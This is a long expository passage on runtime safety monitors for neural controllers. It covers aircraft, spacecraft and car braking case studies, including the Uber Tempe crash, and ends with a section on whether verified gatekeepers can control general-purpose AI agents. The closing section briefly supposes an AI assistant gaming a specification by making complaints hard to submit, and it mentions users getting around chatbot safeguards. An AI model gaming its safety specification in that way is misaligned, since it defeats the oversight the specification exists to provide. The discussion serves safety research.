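Mehmood and colleagues distinguish a *correct* monitor, which accepts only safe plans, from an *optimal* one, which accepts all of them. A monitor that rejected every plan would be correct but useless. They prove that the neural controller keeps control at every step if three conditions hold: each of its commands leaves some safe plan available, the backup controller always finds such a plan when one exists, and the monitor is optimal. If a network meets the first condition, any intervention therefore happens because the backup missed a safe plan or the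 monitor rejected one.

Researchers tested Black-Box Simplex on simulated F-16s that started around a circle and flew towards one another. The backup controller came from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, designed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex was required to keep them 1,500 feet apart and kept them at least 1,600 feet apart, so they stayed much closer to their intended straight paths. With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other under the networks alone, while Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart.

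The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because nobody had tuned the networks to a 1,500-foot limit. But the design also worked with 15 aircraft, with 240 state variables in total. The aircraft crossed the circle in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed, and stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

The monitor made a decision every two seconds, so the computer had to finish each check within that time. A laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, if the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each between decisions, so a real system would probably need faster code or several processors.

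The aircraft tests also assumed that the model was exact. In a separate test with seven simulated robots, the monitor allowed for small errors in sensor readings or motion by computing every position each robot might reach. This took about two milliseconds. But the range of possible positions grew with time, so plans had to leave more room between robots, which brought back some of the caution.

### Adjusting commands instead of replacing them

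A *safety filter* is a monitor that sits between the controller and the machine and changes unsafe commands. The simplest kind switches to the backup controller, as Simplex does. Another kind searches for the safe command closest to the network's output.

For the braking car, let m be the margin from the braking proof, d − v²/(2b). An optimising filter might require that the margin never shrink faster than αm per second, where α is a number the designer chooses. The margin can then approach zero but not cross it. Working out how acceleration affects the margin gives a limit on the acceleration:

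a ≤ b(αm/v − 1).

At 20 metres per second, with b = 5 and α = 1, the filter lets the car hold its speed as long as the margin is at least 20 metres. It requires braking of 2.5 metres per second squared at a margin of 10 metres, and the full 5 only when the margin is zero. It therefore begins to act 60 metres from the obstacle, earlier than the switching monitor, but its interventions are milder. With α = 5, it would start at a margin of 4 metres and brake more abruptly. According to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), controllers derived from a Hamilton–Jacobi solution do not let the margin shrink at all. Designers typically avoid this excessive caution by activating the filter only near the boundary.

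In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) tested switching and optimising filters on a simulated spacecraft approaching another from almost ten kilometres away. One version of each filter checked an explicit formula for the safe set, and the other simulated the backup controller a few seconds ahead. All four kept the spacecraft within its speed limits. Switching with a formula took the least computation. Optimising with a formula took 3.25 times as much, switching with simulation 11.3 times and optimising with simulation 13.3 times. Switching with simulation also made the spacecraft alternate rapidly between its two controllers, which can wear out thrusters or motors on real hardware.

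In this example, verification added no restrictions beyond the specified limits, because the thrusters could keep the spacecraft within those limits from every state that met them. The specification itself was cautious. At a distance of 100 metres, it limits the spacecraft to about 0.6 metres per second, although the thrusters could stop it within that distance from about 4 metres per second. There may be good reasons for this limit, such as a possible thruster fault, but better proof methods would not remove it.

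### What monitors cost drones and rovers

*SOTER* reports one of the few direct measurements of how much a monitor slows a system down. A simulated drone flew a short route in 10 seconds under a fast controller that could cause collisions, in 24 seconds under a safe controller alone, and in 14 seconds when a monitor combined the two. The monitored drone kept about 70% of the fast controller's time advantage over the safe one. For anyone who could not accept the risk of collisions, the alternative was the 24-second flight, so the monitor saved 10 seconds.

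In a longer test of 104 simulated hours, the fast controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time, and the monitor switched to the backup controllers 109 times to avert a possible failure. The drone still crashed 34 times. Each time, the monitor had switched correctly, but the operating system had not run the backup controller soon enough.

The time between checks also affects how much performance is lost. *SOTER*'s monitor checks whether any command could cause a collision within two checking periods, so a longer period moves the switching boundary farther from the obstacles, and the slow controller runs in more of the space. A longer period has the same effect under the braking rule.

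*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) tested a monitor on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The rover needed 0.2 metres to stop from its top speed of 0.8 metres per second. The monitor added 0.2 metres of clearance and a centimetre for objects that might stick out between two sensors. A neural network with this monitor triggered the backup controller in 456 of 10,000 runs.

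### When a monitor improves the network

Phan and colleagues also used the interventions to retrain the network. While the backup controller drove, the system simulated what the network would have done and penalised it for any command that the monitor would have rejected. They tested the network without the monitor from 1,000 starting points, ending a run whenever the monitor would have acted. Before retraining, 100 runs ended this way, and the rover reached its target in 865. After about 71,000 retraining updates, 8 runs ended this way, and the rover reached its target in 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because they did not concentrate on the situations where the network made mistakes.

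They repeated the experiment with a simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes. They had deliberately undertrained its network, and at first every test run ended in a dose that the monitor would have rejected. After only 61 updates, none did, and the average score per run was 2.9 times as high. Most of that increase came from longer runs, since a run stopped at the first rejected dose. The score per time step rose by about a quarter.

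A monitor can also help during initial training, but the result depends on how the network learns from the interventions. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 networks by reinforcement learning, with ten random starting points for each method, because earlier comparisons were often unfair. When they reran published code under equal conditions, almost all the claimed improvements from safe training methods disappeared.

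The table gives their results for a two-dimensional spacecraft-docking task, using a switching monitor and one of the two learning algorithms they tested. The last two columns are averages per run with the monitor on.

| How the network was trained | Docked, monitor on | Docked, monitor off | Interventions | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 | 451 |
| No monitor, penalty for breaking limits | 67% | 68% | 1.0 | 763 |
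| Monitor, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 | 349 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.1 | 710 |
| Monitor, network learns the corrected commands | 0% | 0% | 371 | 371 |

The network trained without a monitor or a penalty docked more often with a monitor than without one, even though the monitor overrode it in about 60% of steps. The network that had learned to avoid interventions docked in 88% of runs with the monitor and 89% without, a difference well within the variation between networks.

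But a low number of interventions can hide a loss of performance. The network penalized for interventions took about twice as many steps per run as the unpenalized one, with a similar success rate. It had learned to fly more slowly, so some of the lost speed came from the network's own caution rather than from the monitor's interventions.

Networks can also come to depend on the monitor. With a version that simulated the backup controller, networks trained without a penalty docked in 92% of runs when the monitor was on and 34% when it was off. Training on the corrected commands gives a network little opportunity to learn to avoid mistakes, because its mistakes have no consequences during training. This method failed completely in the table's example, and Phan and colleagues saw similar failures with a simulated pendulum. Networks trained only on corrected commands produced an unrecoverable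 command in all 1,000 test runs, whereas networks penalised for such commands produced none.

### Auto GCAS and the 1.5-second limit

According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off if it annoys them. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably cause pilots to do so, and they would then lose all its protection.

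To find out what counts as interfering, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much time each pilot had left before a recovery would scrape the ground, and used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less time than that remaining, its designers don't count the intervention as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

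The braking monitor would meet this limit on a dry road. It intervenes at 42.8 metres when braking could start as late as 25 metres, which at 20 metres per second is 0.9 seconds earlier than necessary. However, drivers and passengers may be less tolerant of early interventions than fighter pilots, and full braking on a busy road is itself dangerous.

Auto GCAS keeps nuisance activations rare partly by giving up coverage. It does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow to recover. For low-level flying, pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety buffers that gives less protection. The system also has only one recovery manoeuvre. A larger set could allow later interventions, but pilots know this one from their training, which helped them trust the system. Its record is strong evidence that a monitor can leave a skilled controller almost entirely free,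 but the designers did not require it to prevent every crash.

### Whether the gap widens as controllers improve

Replacing the network with a better one does not change the verified safe set. Whether the monitor then gives up more performance depends on how much of the new network's improvement relies on leaving that set.

If a neural controller uses its skill to avoid trouble, the monitor will intervene less often, as with the retrained rover and the docking networks that were penalized for interventions. Engineers can reduce interventions further by adding layers that correct the network before the verified monitor has to act. A better driver in ordinary traffic would probably also need fewer interventions, since looking further ahead reduces the need for hard braking.

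If the new network instead operates closer to the true limits, the monitor will limit its performance more. A network that could estimate the road's grip accurately might safely approach obstacles at speeds that the monitor does not allow. The difference grows with speed. At 20 metres per second, the monitor based on 5 metres per second squared of braking intervenes 18 metres before the last safe point on a dry road. At 40 metres per second, it intervenes 66 metres before that point. In racing, close-formation flight and emergency manoeuvres, a controller performs better if it can use that space.

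None of these experiments compares successive, much more capable controllers under the same monitor, so there is no measured trend. Engineers can expect the network to change more often than the monitor, because under runtime assurance a new network needs no new safety proof, while a larger verified safe set does. To recover the 15 metres on dry roads, the monitor would also need a reliable measurement of the road's current grip.

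## When the monitor depends on machine-learned perception

The braking monitor compares the distance to the nearest obstacle with the distance the car needs to stop. Its proof assumes the obstacle distance is correct. In a self-driving car, that distance comes from the *local model*, the system's current picture of its surroundings, which records the road layout and the positions of vehicles, pedestrians and obstructions. Software builds the local model from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), usually using machine learning.

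### Assuredly and unassuredly guarded systems

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system *assuredly guarded* if it has a well-assured monitor that uses no machine learning, either to perceive or to act. If the monitor depends on machine learning, the system is *unassuredly guarded*.

A monitor can be trusted to keep a drone inside a *geofence*, a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system supplies the drone's position, the monitor compares it with the fence's coordinates, and a conventional guidance system turns the drone back if it gets too close to the boundary. None of these parts has to recognise anything. Engineers can sometimes make another job equally simple by redesigning it. For example, an autonomous shuttle bus on its own fenced track does not need to tell cyclists from lamp posts.

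A car on a public road has to avoid pedestrians, and nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, so the proved rule requires about 43 metres of clear road. A pedestrian is 30 metres ahead and a parked van is 90 metres ahead, but the perception software misses the pedestrian. The monitor correctly calculates that the smallest distance in its list is 90 metres, which is more than 43, and lets the car drive on. Every theorem about the monitor's code is still true, but the assumption that the list contains the nearest obstacle is false.

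Learned perception also undermines the bound obtained by multiplying the controller's probability of failure on demand by the monitor's probability of being imperfect. A learned perception system will almost certainly miss a pedestrian eventually, so the monitor's probability of being imperfect is practically 1, and the bound is no better than for the neural controller alone. If the controller and the monitor share one local model, they will also tend to fail at the same time.

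### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second). The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the car's software classified her. The first classification was based on radar data and the rest on lidar data.

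| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
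| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not calculate how the object was moving. It then treated the object as stationary or, if classified as a vehicle or bicycle, as following its lane. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a marked crossing.

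The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres and expected the operator to step in. The operator was looking down at a television programme on her phone. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

A braking monitor working from the same local model would have had little time to help. Under the proved rule it needs about 43 metres, and the car was that far away roughly 2.3 seconds before impact. At that point the local model predicted that a bicycle would stay in the next lane, so a monitor that relied on the predicted path would not have braked. Braking for every object in the next lane would make the car undriveable.

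The local model first placed the object partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when it was about 28 metres ahead. Uber's software planned to steer around it. The dry road allowed braking of about 9 metres per second squared, enough to stop in just over 21 metres. A monitor that braked fully at that moment could have stopped the car in time if the brakes reached full force within about a third of a second.

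A monitor using the same sensors could have done better if it had kept its own record of positions and ignored the labels. Whatever the object was, its successive positions formed a path across the road towards the car's lane. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's history when the object's classification changes. In his 2018 slides, *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, Rushby wrote that monitors "would surely have prevented" this crash. That is plausible for a monitor that tracks objects itself, but much less so for one that takes its predictions from the system it checks.

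The car did have a separate monitor. Volvo had fitted automatic emergency braking, with its own radar and camera, but Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but the NTSB also cites a track test in which the same model of car, approaching a dummy pushing a bicycle, either stopped in time or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's system on.

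### Automatic emergency braking as a monitor

Emergency braking can work without machine learning, using a simple sensor such as radar and a formula for the car's motion. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, consider strong assurance feasible for such a system within narrow limits, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. That would not apply to every system on sale, since some use learned perception.

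However, simple sensors lead to crude interventions. Radar may detect an object ahead without distinguishing a concrete block from an empty cardboard box, so the monitor has to brake hard for both. It may also brake when the neural controller was about to steer around the obstacle. Sudden stops can cause rear-end collisions. To avoid triggering the monitor, the controller may have to reject safe manoeuvres and choose worse ones. A monitor with richer perception could detect trouble earlier and respond more gently, but nobody knows how to assure that perception. Designers therefore have to choose between crude interventions that passengers may not accept and a monitor they cannot fully trust.

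Ordinary cars provide evidence of what emergency braking can do. For *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49.1% less often, and the reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries. Newer versions were 53% effective, compared with 44% for older ones.

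The results for pedestrians and cyclists are much weaker. Cars with the pedestrian version of emergency braking had only 8.5% fewer frontal crashes with them. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. Emergency braking therefore works best against a large metal object straight ahead, and the Uber pedestrian was a harder case.

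These figures somewhat understate what the equipment can do, because PARTS knew whether a car had it but not whether the driver had turned it off. The figures also come from systems that assist human drivers, who make different mistakes from neural controllers. Even so, a monitor that prevented half of all collisions would only halve the accident rate, and a strong safety case needs a monitor that fails on no more than perhaps one demand in 1,000.

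The PARTS data contain little information about false activations. PARTS counted police-reported crashes, so a needless stop that caused no crash does not appear. Its rear-end figure covers cars that hit the vehicle in front, so it also excludes cars that braked needlessly and were struck from behind. Uber's decision to delay emergency braking suggests that developers take false activations seriously.

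A 2024 US rule requires automatic emergency braking on all new cars by September 2029. The systems must brake for vehicles ahead at up to 90 miles per hour and for pedestrians at up to 45. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that in November the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology had progressed less than expected. A road-safety group called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

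### Separate sensors and diverse perception

If one perception system can miss a pedestrian, designers can add a second for the monitor, with different sensors, a different network and different training data. The second system's task can also be easier. The controller has to identify cyclists and detect where pedestrians are looking so that it can predict what they will do, but the monitor could leave objects unlabelled and keep a generous safety margin around each one.

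As with two controllers, designers cannot multiply the failure rates, because some scenes are hard for any system. In San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian, who ended up beneath a driverless taxi run by the company Cruise. The taxi then dragged the pedestrian several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such an event. Two networks that had never processed such a scene could easily both fail on it. If each misses one pedestrian in 10,000, multiplying the rates gives one in 100 million for the pair, but the true figure could be as high as one in 10,000.

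Testing cannot settle which figure is right, because engineers would need about 300 million realistic encounters without a joint miss to show with 95% confidence that a pair misses no more than one pedestrian in 100 million. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) therefore advises designers to use diversity but not to assume independence, and to base estimates of joint failure on experiments where possible. Diverse perception usually improves reliability, but it is hard to show by how much in a particular car.

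Two systems also disagree at times, and the designer has to decide how the car responds. Suppose each system falsely reports an obstacle once every 50 hours. If the car brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle, it could make a needless stop every 25 hours. If it brakes only when both agree, needless stops become rare, but the car won't brake for a pedestrian that either system misses.

Merging the results into a single local model avoids this conflict but can introduce new errors, as it did in the Uber car. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer a method called *predictive processing*, which many researchers believe resembles human perception. The system predicts from its local model what the sensors will report next, and adjusts the model when the prediction is wrong. Small errors lead to small adjustments, while a large error triggers a slower process that looks for an explanation. For example,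 if a car that the system has been following suddenly vanishes, this process might infer that a white lorry, invisible against the clouds, has come between them. The system could then add the lorry to the local model and change lanes. The Uber software did roughly the reverse when it discarded an object's movement history each time it changed the object's label. But Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence in predictive processing, because its parts are still machine-learned.

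### Layers on the nuclear model

Nuclear power stations show how a component with modest assurance can still be useful. A control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range, a limitation system intervenes but keeps the plant running. If the plant exceeds its safety limits anyway, a shutdown system stops the reactor. The safety case depends on the shutdown system, but the limitation system makes disruptive and expensive shutdowns rarer.

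In a car, the neural controller would correspond to the control system and simple emergency braking to the shutdown system. A safety system with its own learned perception would sit between them and correct the controller early and gently. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a controller that identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. If the emergency system were the only check, the car would brake hard at the last moment. A safety system that detected the object sooner, even without identifying it, could move the car into another lane.

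Engineers then need to show only that the safety system is modestly reliable. Suppose the controller's mistakes would trigger emergency braking once every 100 hours, and the safety system corrects nine in ten of them. Emergency stops would happen once every 1,000 hours, a rate that engineers can check by testing. If the safety system performs worse than expected, passengers experience more hard stops, but the emergency system still prevents the collisions it was built to prevent.

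The middle layer is much less useful if it shares the controller's local model. Several published proposals do this, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which checks whether the car's planned actions could create a dangerous situation. If a pedestrian is missing from the shared model, neither layer will react, and only the emergency brake can prevent a collision.

### Monitors for narrow operating conditions

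A single emergency monitor for every road will often be too cautious on some and too late on others. Bloomfield and Rushby propose several monitors, each for a narrow set of conditions that they call a *micro-ODD* (an operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which a system may operate). For example, a monitor for dense traffic could use forward-looking radar to trigger hard braking, while one for open highways could use cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead and reduce the car's speed.

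Running all these monitors at once could cause too many false alarms, so a selector has to identify the current conditions and activate the right one. The safety case then also depends on the selector, because a mistake could turn off the monitor the car needs. Bloomfield and Rushby think the selector's task is simple enough to perform without machine learning, or with a learned component that engineers could credibly trust. Telling a highway from a city street is easier than finding every pedestrian, but roadworks could put workers on foot on a highway that the selector classifies as vehicles-only.

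The table lists the eight arrangements that Bloomfield and Rushby compare. Each has a neural controller that uses learned perception. Here, a "conventional monitor" has its own simple local model, and an "action monitor" is conventional code that checks commands against a learned local model.

| What checks the controller | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | No |
| Conventional monitor | Yes |
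| Action monitor sharing the controller's local model | No |
| Action monitor sharing the controller's local model, and a conventional monitor | Yes |
| Action monitor with a separate learned local model | No |
| Action monitor, with diverse perception systems feeding one local model | Weakly |
| Action monitor with diverse perception, and a conventional monitor | Yes |
| Action monitor with diverse perception, and several conventional monitors with an assured selector | Yes |

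Every arrangement rated "yes" includes a conventional monitor, because only the monitor has a local model that engineers can assure by traditional methods. Diverse perception is rated "weakly" when the systems contribute to one model. When each system keeps its own model and nothing compares the models, there is no basis for trusting either.

A "yes" covers only the hazards that the conventional monitor can detect and handle. For the geofenced drone, leaving the fence may be the only hazard that matters. For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which emergency braking addresses. They argue that the many causes may not matter at the last second, because the car can then do little except brake or swerve. A set of simple monitors might therefore be enough, but someone would still have to show that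 it always triggers the right response.

### The case for making perception trustworthy

Bloomfield and Rushby's policy is to trust learned components as little as possible, which they call the *dependability perspective*. The opposing *trustworthiness perspective* is that careful training, testing and analysis can justify confidence in the learned components themselves.

The Uber crash is an argument for the second view. Fortune (2019) reports that, according to Uber, its revised software would have identified the pedestrian and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. The car was then about 76 metres away and could have stopped by braking at 2.6 metres per second squared, less than a third of what the road allowed. A monitor that brakes only at the last second could not have stopped the car so gently. Better perception also helps with hazards that no simple monitor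 covers.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote a template for arguing that a sensor with learned perception is safe. It combines evidence from real and simulated trials with evidence about the data, the training and the checks on the finished network. It also lists reasons to doubt each claim, which the developer has to answer.

But Uber revised its software after learning what had gone wrong, so its success on that scene is weak evidence of how it would handle the next unusual one. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. Robustness proofs do not supply the missing evidence, because a network can give the same wrong answer for every input a proof covers. Bloomfield and Rushby also note that such methods have not scaled to a self-driving car's object detector. They conclude that trustworthy perception is good practice but not yet an adequate basis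 for an assured local model. They accept that a car needs both approaches, because the quality of its perception determines how often the emergency monitor has to act.

### Monitoring perception while the car drives

Researchers have recently tried to detect perception failures as they happen. A missed pedestrian is hard to detect because the planning software receives an ordinary list of objects, with nothing to indicate that one is absent.

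*Out-of-distribution detection*, a common approach, flags inputs that differ from the training data. But a detector can miss pedestrians in ordinary scenes and find them all in unusual ones. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) instead trains a monitor directly on whether the detector missed a person. *TRIM* (2026) tracks the internal activity of a lidar-based detector over time, because failures often develop gradually as a view becomes blocked or a sensor degrades. On nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, it recognised failures better than an otherwise matched monitor that used one frame at a time. It requires no changes to the detector.

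Such a monitor could slow the car down when the car's perception is probably incomplete. But the monitor is itself a learned component, so a car that relied on it would still lack an assured safeguard. It fits best in the middle layer of the nuclear model, where it only needs to reduce the number of emergency stops.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) goes further and corrects the perception system's output before it reaches the controller. The method uses data to work out which true situations could lie behind each output, and bases the correction on them. A theorem guarantees safety if the true situation is always among those the method allows for. In 54 simulated drives, the car was safe every time with perfect perception but only 9 times with learned perception. With the correction, it was safe in those 9 drives and in 33 of the other 45. In the remaining 12, the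 true situation was not among those the method allowed for, so the theorem did not apply. Allowing for more possibilities would cover more of these cases, but it would probably also make the car brake more often for obstacles that were not there.

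## Whether verified monitors can bound general-purpose AI

The braking proof holds for any neural controller because the controller can affect the distance to the obstacle only through the car's acceleration, and two equations describe that effect. A *software agent* built on a language model can act in many more ways, such as running commands, editing files, sending emails and spending money, and the consequences often depend on what other people and programs do next. Whether a monitor can bound such an agent depends on how much of these actions and their consequences a formal model would have to include.

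### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending formal guarantees to AI in general. They argue that testing cannot justify enough confidence in powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, for example, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A *guaranteed safe* system would have three parts:

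- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it does not.

The braking monitor fits this scheme. The world model is the equations of motion together with the limits on braking, acceleration and the time between checks. The specification is that the distance to the obstacle stays above zero, and the verifier is a theorem prover.

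The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier has to approve its outputs before they take effect. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that modelling the world may be easier than understanding the AI. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each part of its proposed framework by how much safety it would provide. World models range from trained simulators that nobody can inspect to models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from informal tests to proofs short enough for a person to read.

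During operation, another monitor would check whether events still match the world model, and a backup system would take over if they did not. Engineers could also approve the AI for a limited period at a time, so that verification would only need to cover that period.

### Machines that refuse to act without a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make a more ambitious case, which they call the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

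1. However intelligent an AI becomes, it cannot prove a false statement or do something that is provably impossible.
2. Cheap and reliable machines can check a proof, even one that no person could have found.
3. People can therefore demand a safety proof for each program or action without trusting the AI that wrote it.

Tegmark and Omohundro would build this demand into hardware. A graphics processor would run only programs that came with a proof that they followed its rules, and a drone or a DNA synthesiser would check a proof before acting. A terrorist group trying to make and spread a virus would then face a separate check at every stage. AI would discover useful methods and rewrite them as ordinary code with proofs attached, so most of the approved programs would not be neural networks.

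The first two premises are sound if the proof checker is correct, although the false Collatz proof shows that checkers can contain bugs. The conclusion also requires a formal statement of what "safe" means in the real world. Critics mainly dispute Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems".

### Modelling biology and people

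Proving that a new virus is harmless would require predicting what it does to a human body. Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this is far off. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells and some harms take years to appear. The effects of a chatbot's answer are perhaps even harder to model, because a user might post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, and the modeller would not know whose mind to include.

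A reader commenting on Dickson's post objects that the proposals include much narrower tasks, such as building a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain known pathogens. The objection is fair because the machine could compare each order with a list and would need no model of the body. But the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list. Dalrymple and colleagues also give a harder example, in which an AI verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set limit.

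Their more general reply is that a world model can be inexact and allow for a set of possible human behaviours, provided the verifier checks all of them. The braking proof treats the neural controller this way, and engineers could treat pedestrians the same way. Suppose pedestrians can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. A car that needs four seconds to stop would have to allow for each of them moving up to 8 metres. The car would be very cautious in a city, but engineers would not need to model why people cross roads.

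Nobody knows of a comparable limit on how people react to a message. If the model allows every reaction, the verifier has to reject nearly every email, because some reaction to it leads to harm. If the model excludes some reactions, someone has to justify leaving them out. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, asks how anyone could construct such a set of allowed reactions for human psychology. This seems to be the hardest question for applying the method to AI that talks to people.

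Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans against humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. But such an AI would need to predict the results of only one successful plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan. The AI's knowledge might also be spread across billions of weights that no expert could audit.

They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include a bound on its own error. If the probability that it is wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 1,000, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only 37%. Raising it to 99.9% requires an ε of about one in a million, and it is hard to see what evidence could support such a figure for a model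 of society.

### Specifying harm

Even a perfect world model would not determine which outcomes count as harmful. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty with the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Engineers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network.

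A measurable substitute can fail once an AI optimises for it. For example, if the specification limits the number of complaints, an assistant could meet it by making complaints hard to submit. Dickson describes a similar problem with misinformation, where a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do. They expect AI to help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them differ. They also point out that engineers can sometimes specify how a whole system should behave when they cannot specify its parts. No formula defines a pedestrian in an image, but "the car does not touch a person" is fairly easy to state in terms of positions. The proof would still depend on the car's perception for those positions.

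Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, welcome guaranteed safe AI as an exception to safety proposals that rely on weak tests and adjustments to the AI itself. But they divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps and find that guaranteed safe AI covers only three: describing the environment, writing safety requirements and verifying the system. It does not explicitly include analyzing what could go wrong, validating the requirements or making the overall safety argument, which they consider the most difficult and failure-prone steps. They write that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from failed verification, and that the failures came from requirements, as with the 737 MAX.

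General-purpose AI makes these steps harder because its developers do not know where others will use it. A hospital and a bank might install the same language model but face different hazards.

### Matching the proof to the machine

Dickson compares the proposals with the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that the software would not fail because of its own bugs. The result did not cover the landing itself or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes around 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

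A buyer also needs to know that the proof describes the machine they bought. An inspector might have to take a DNA synthesiser apart to rule out a hidden change, and someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect it. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspections.

One proposed remedy is hardware that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it, so that a modified machine can no longer pass as the approved one. That would help, but engineers would have to show that every kind of tampering triggers the erasure.

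Dickson accepts that AI is likely to help with writing proofs, as it did in 2026, but expects major help with modelling and specification to come only with superintelligence, if at all. The 2026 proofs about software libraries are weak evidence against this view, because they needed no model of people or the physical world.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

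The programme has since changed course. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that Dalrymple cancelled a plan to fund a team developing specialised AI because general models seemed likely to acquire the same abilities anyway. Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), reports that ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before.

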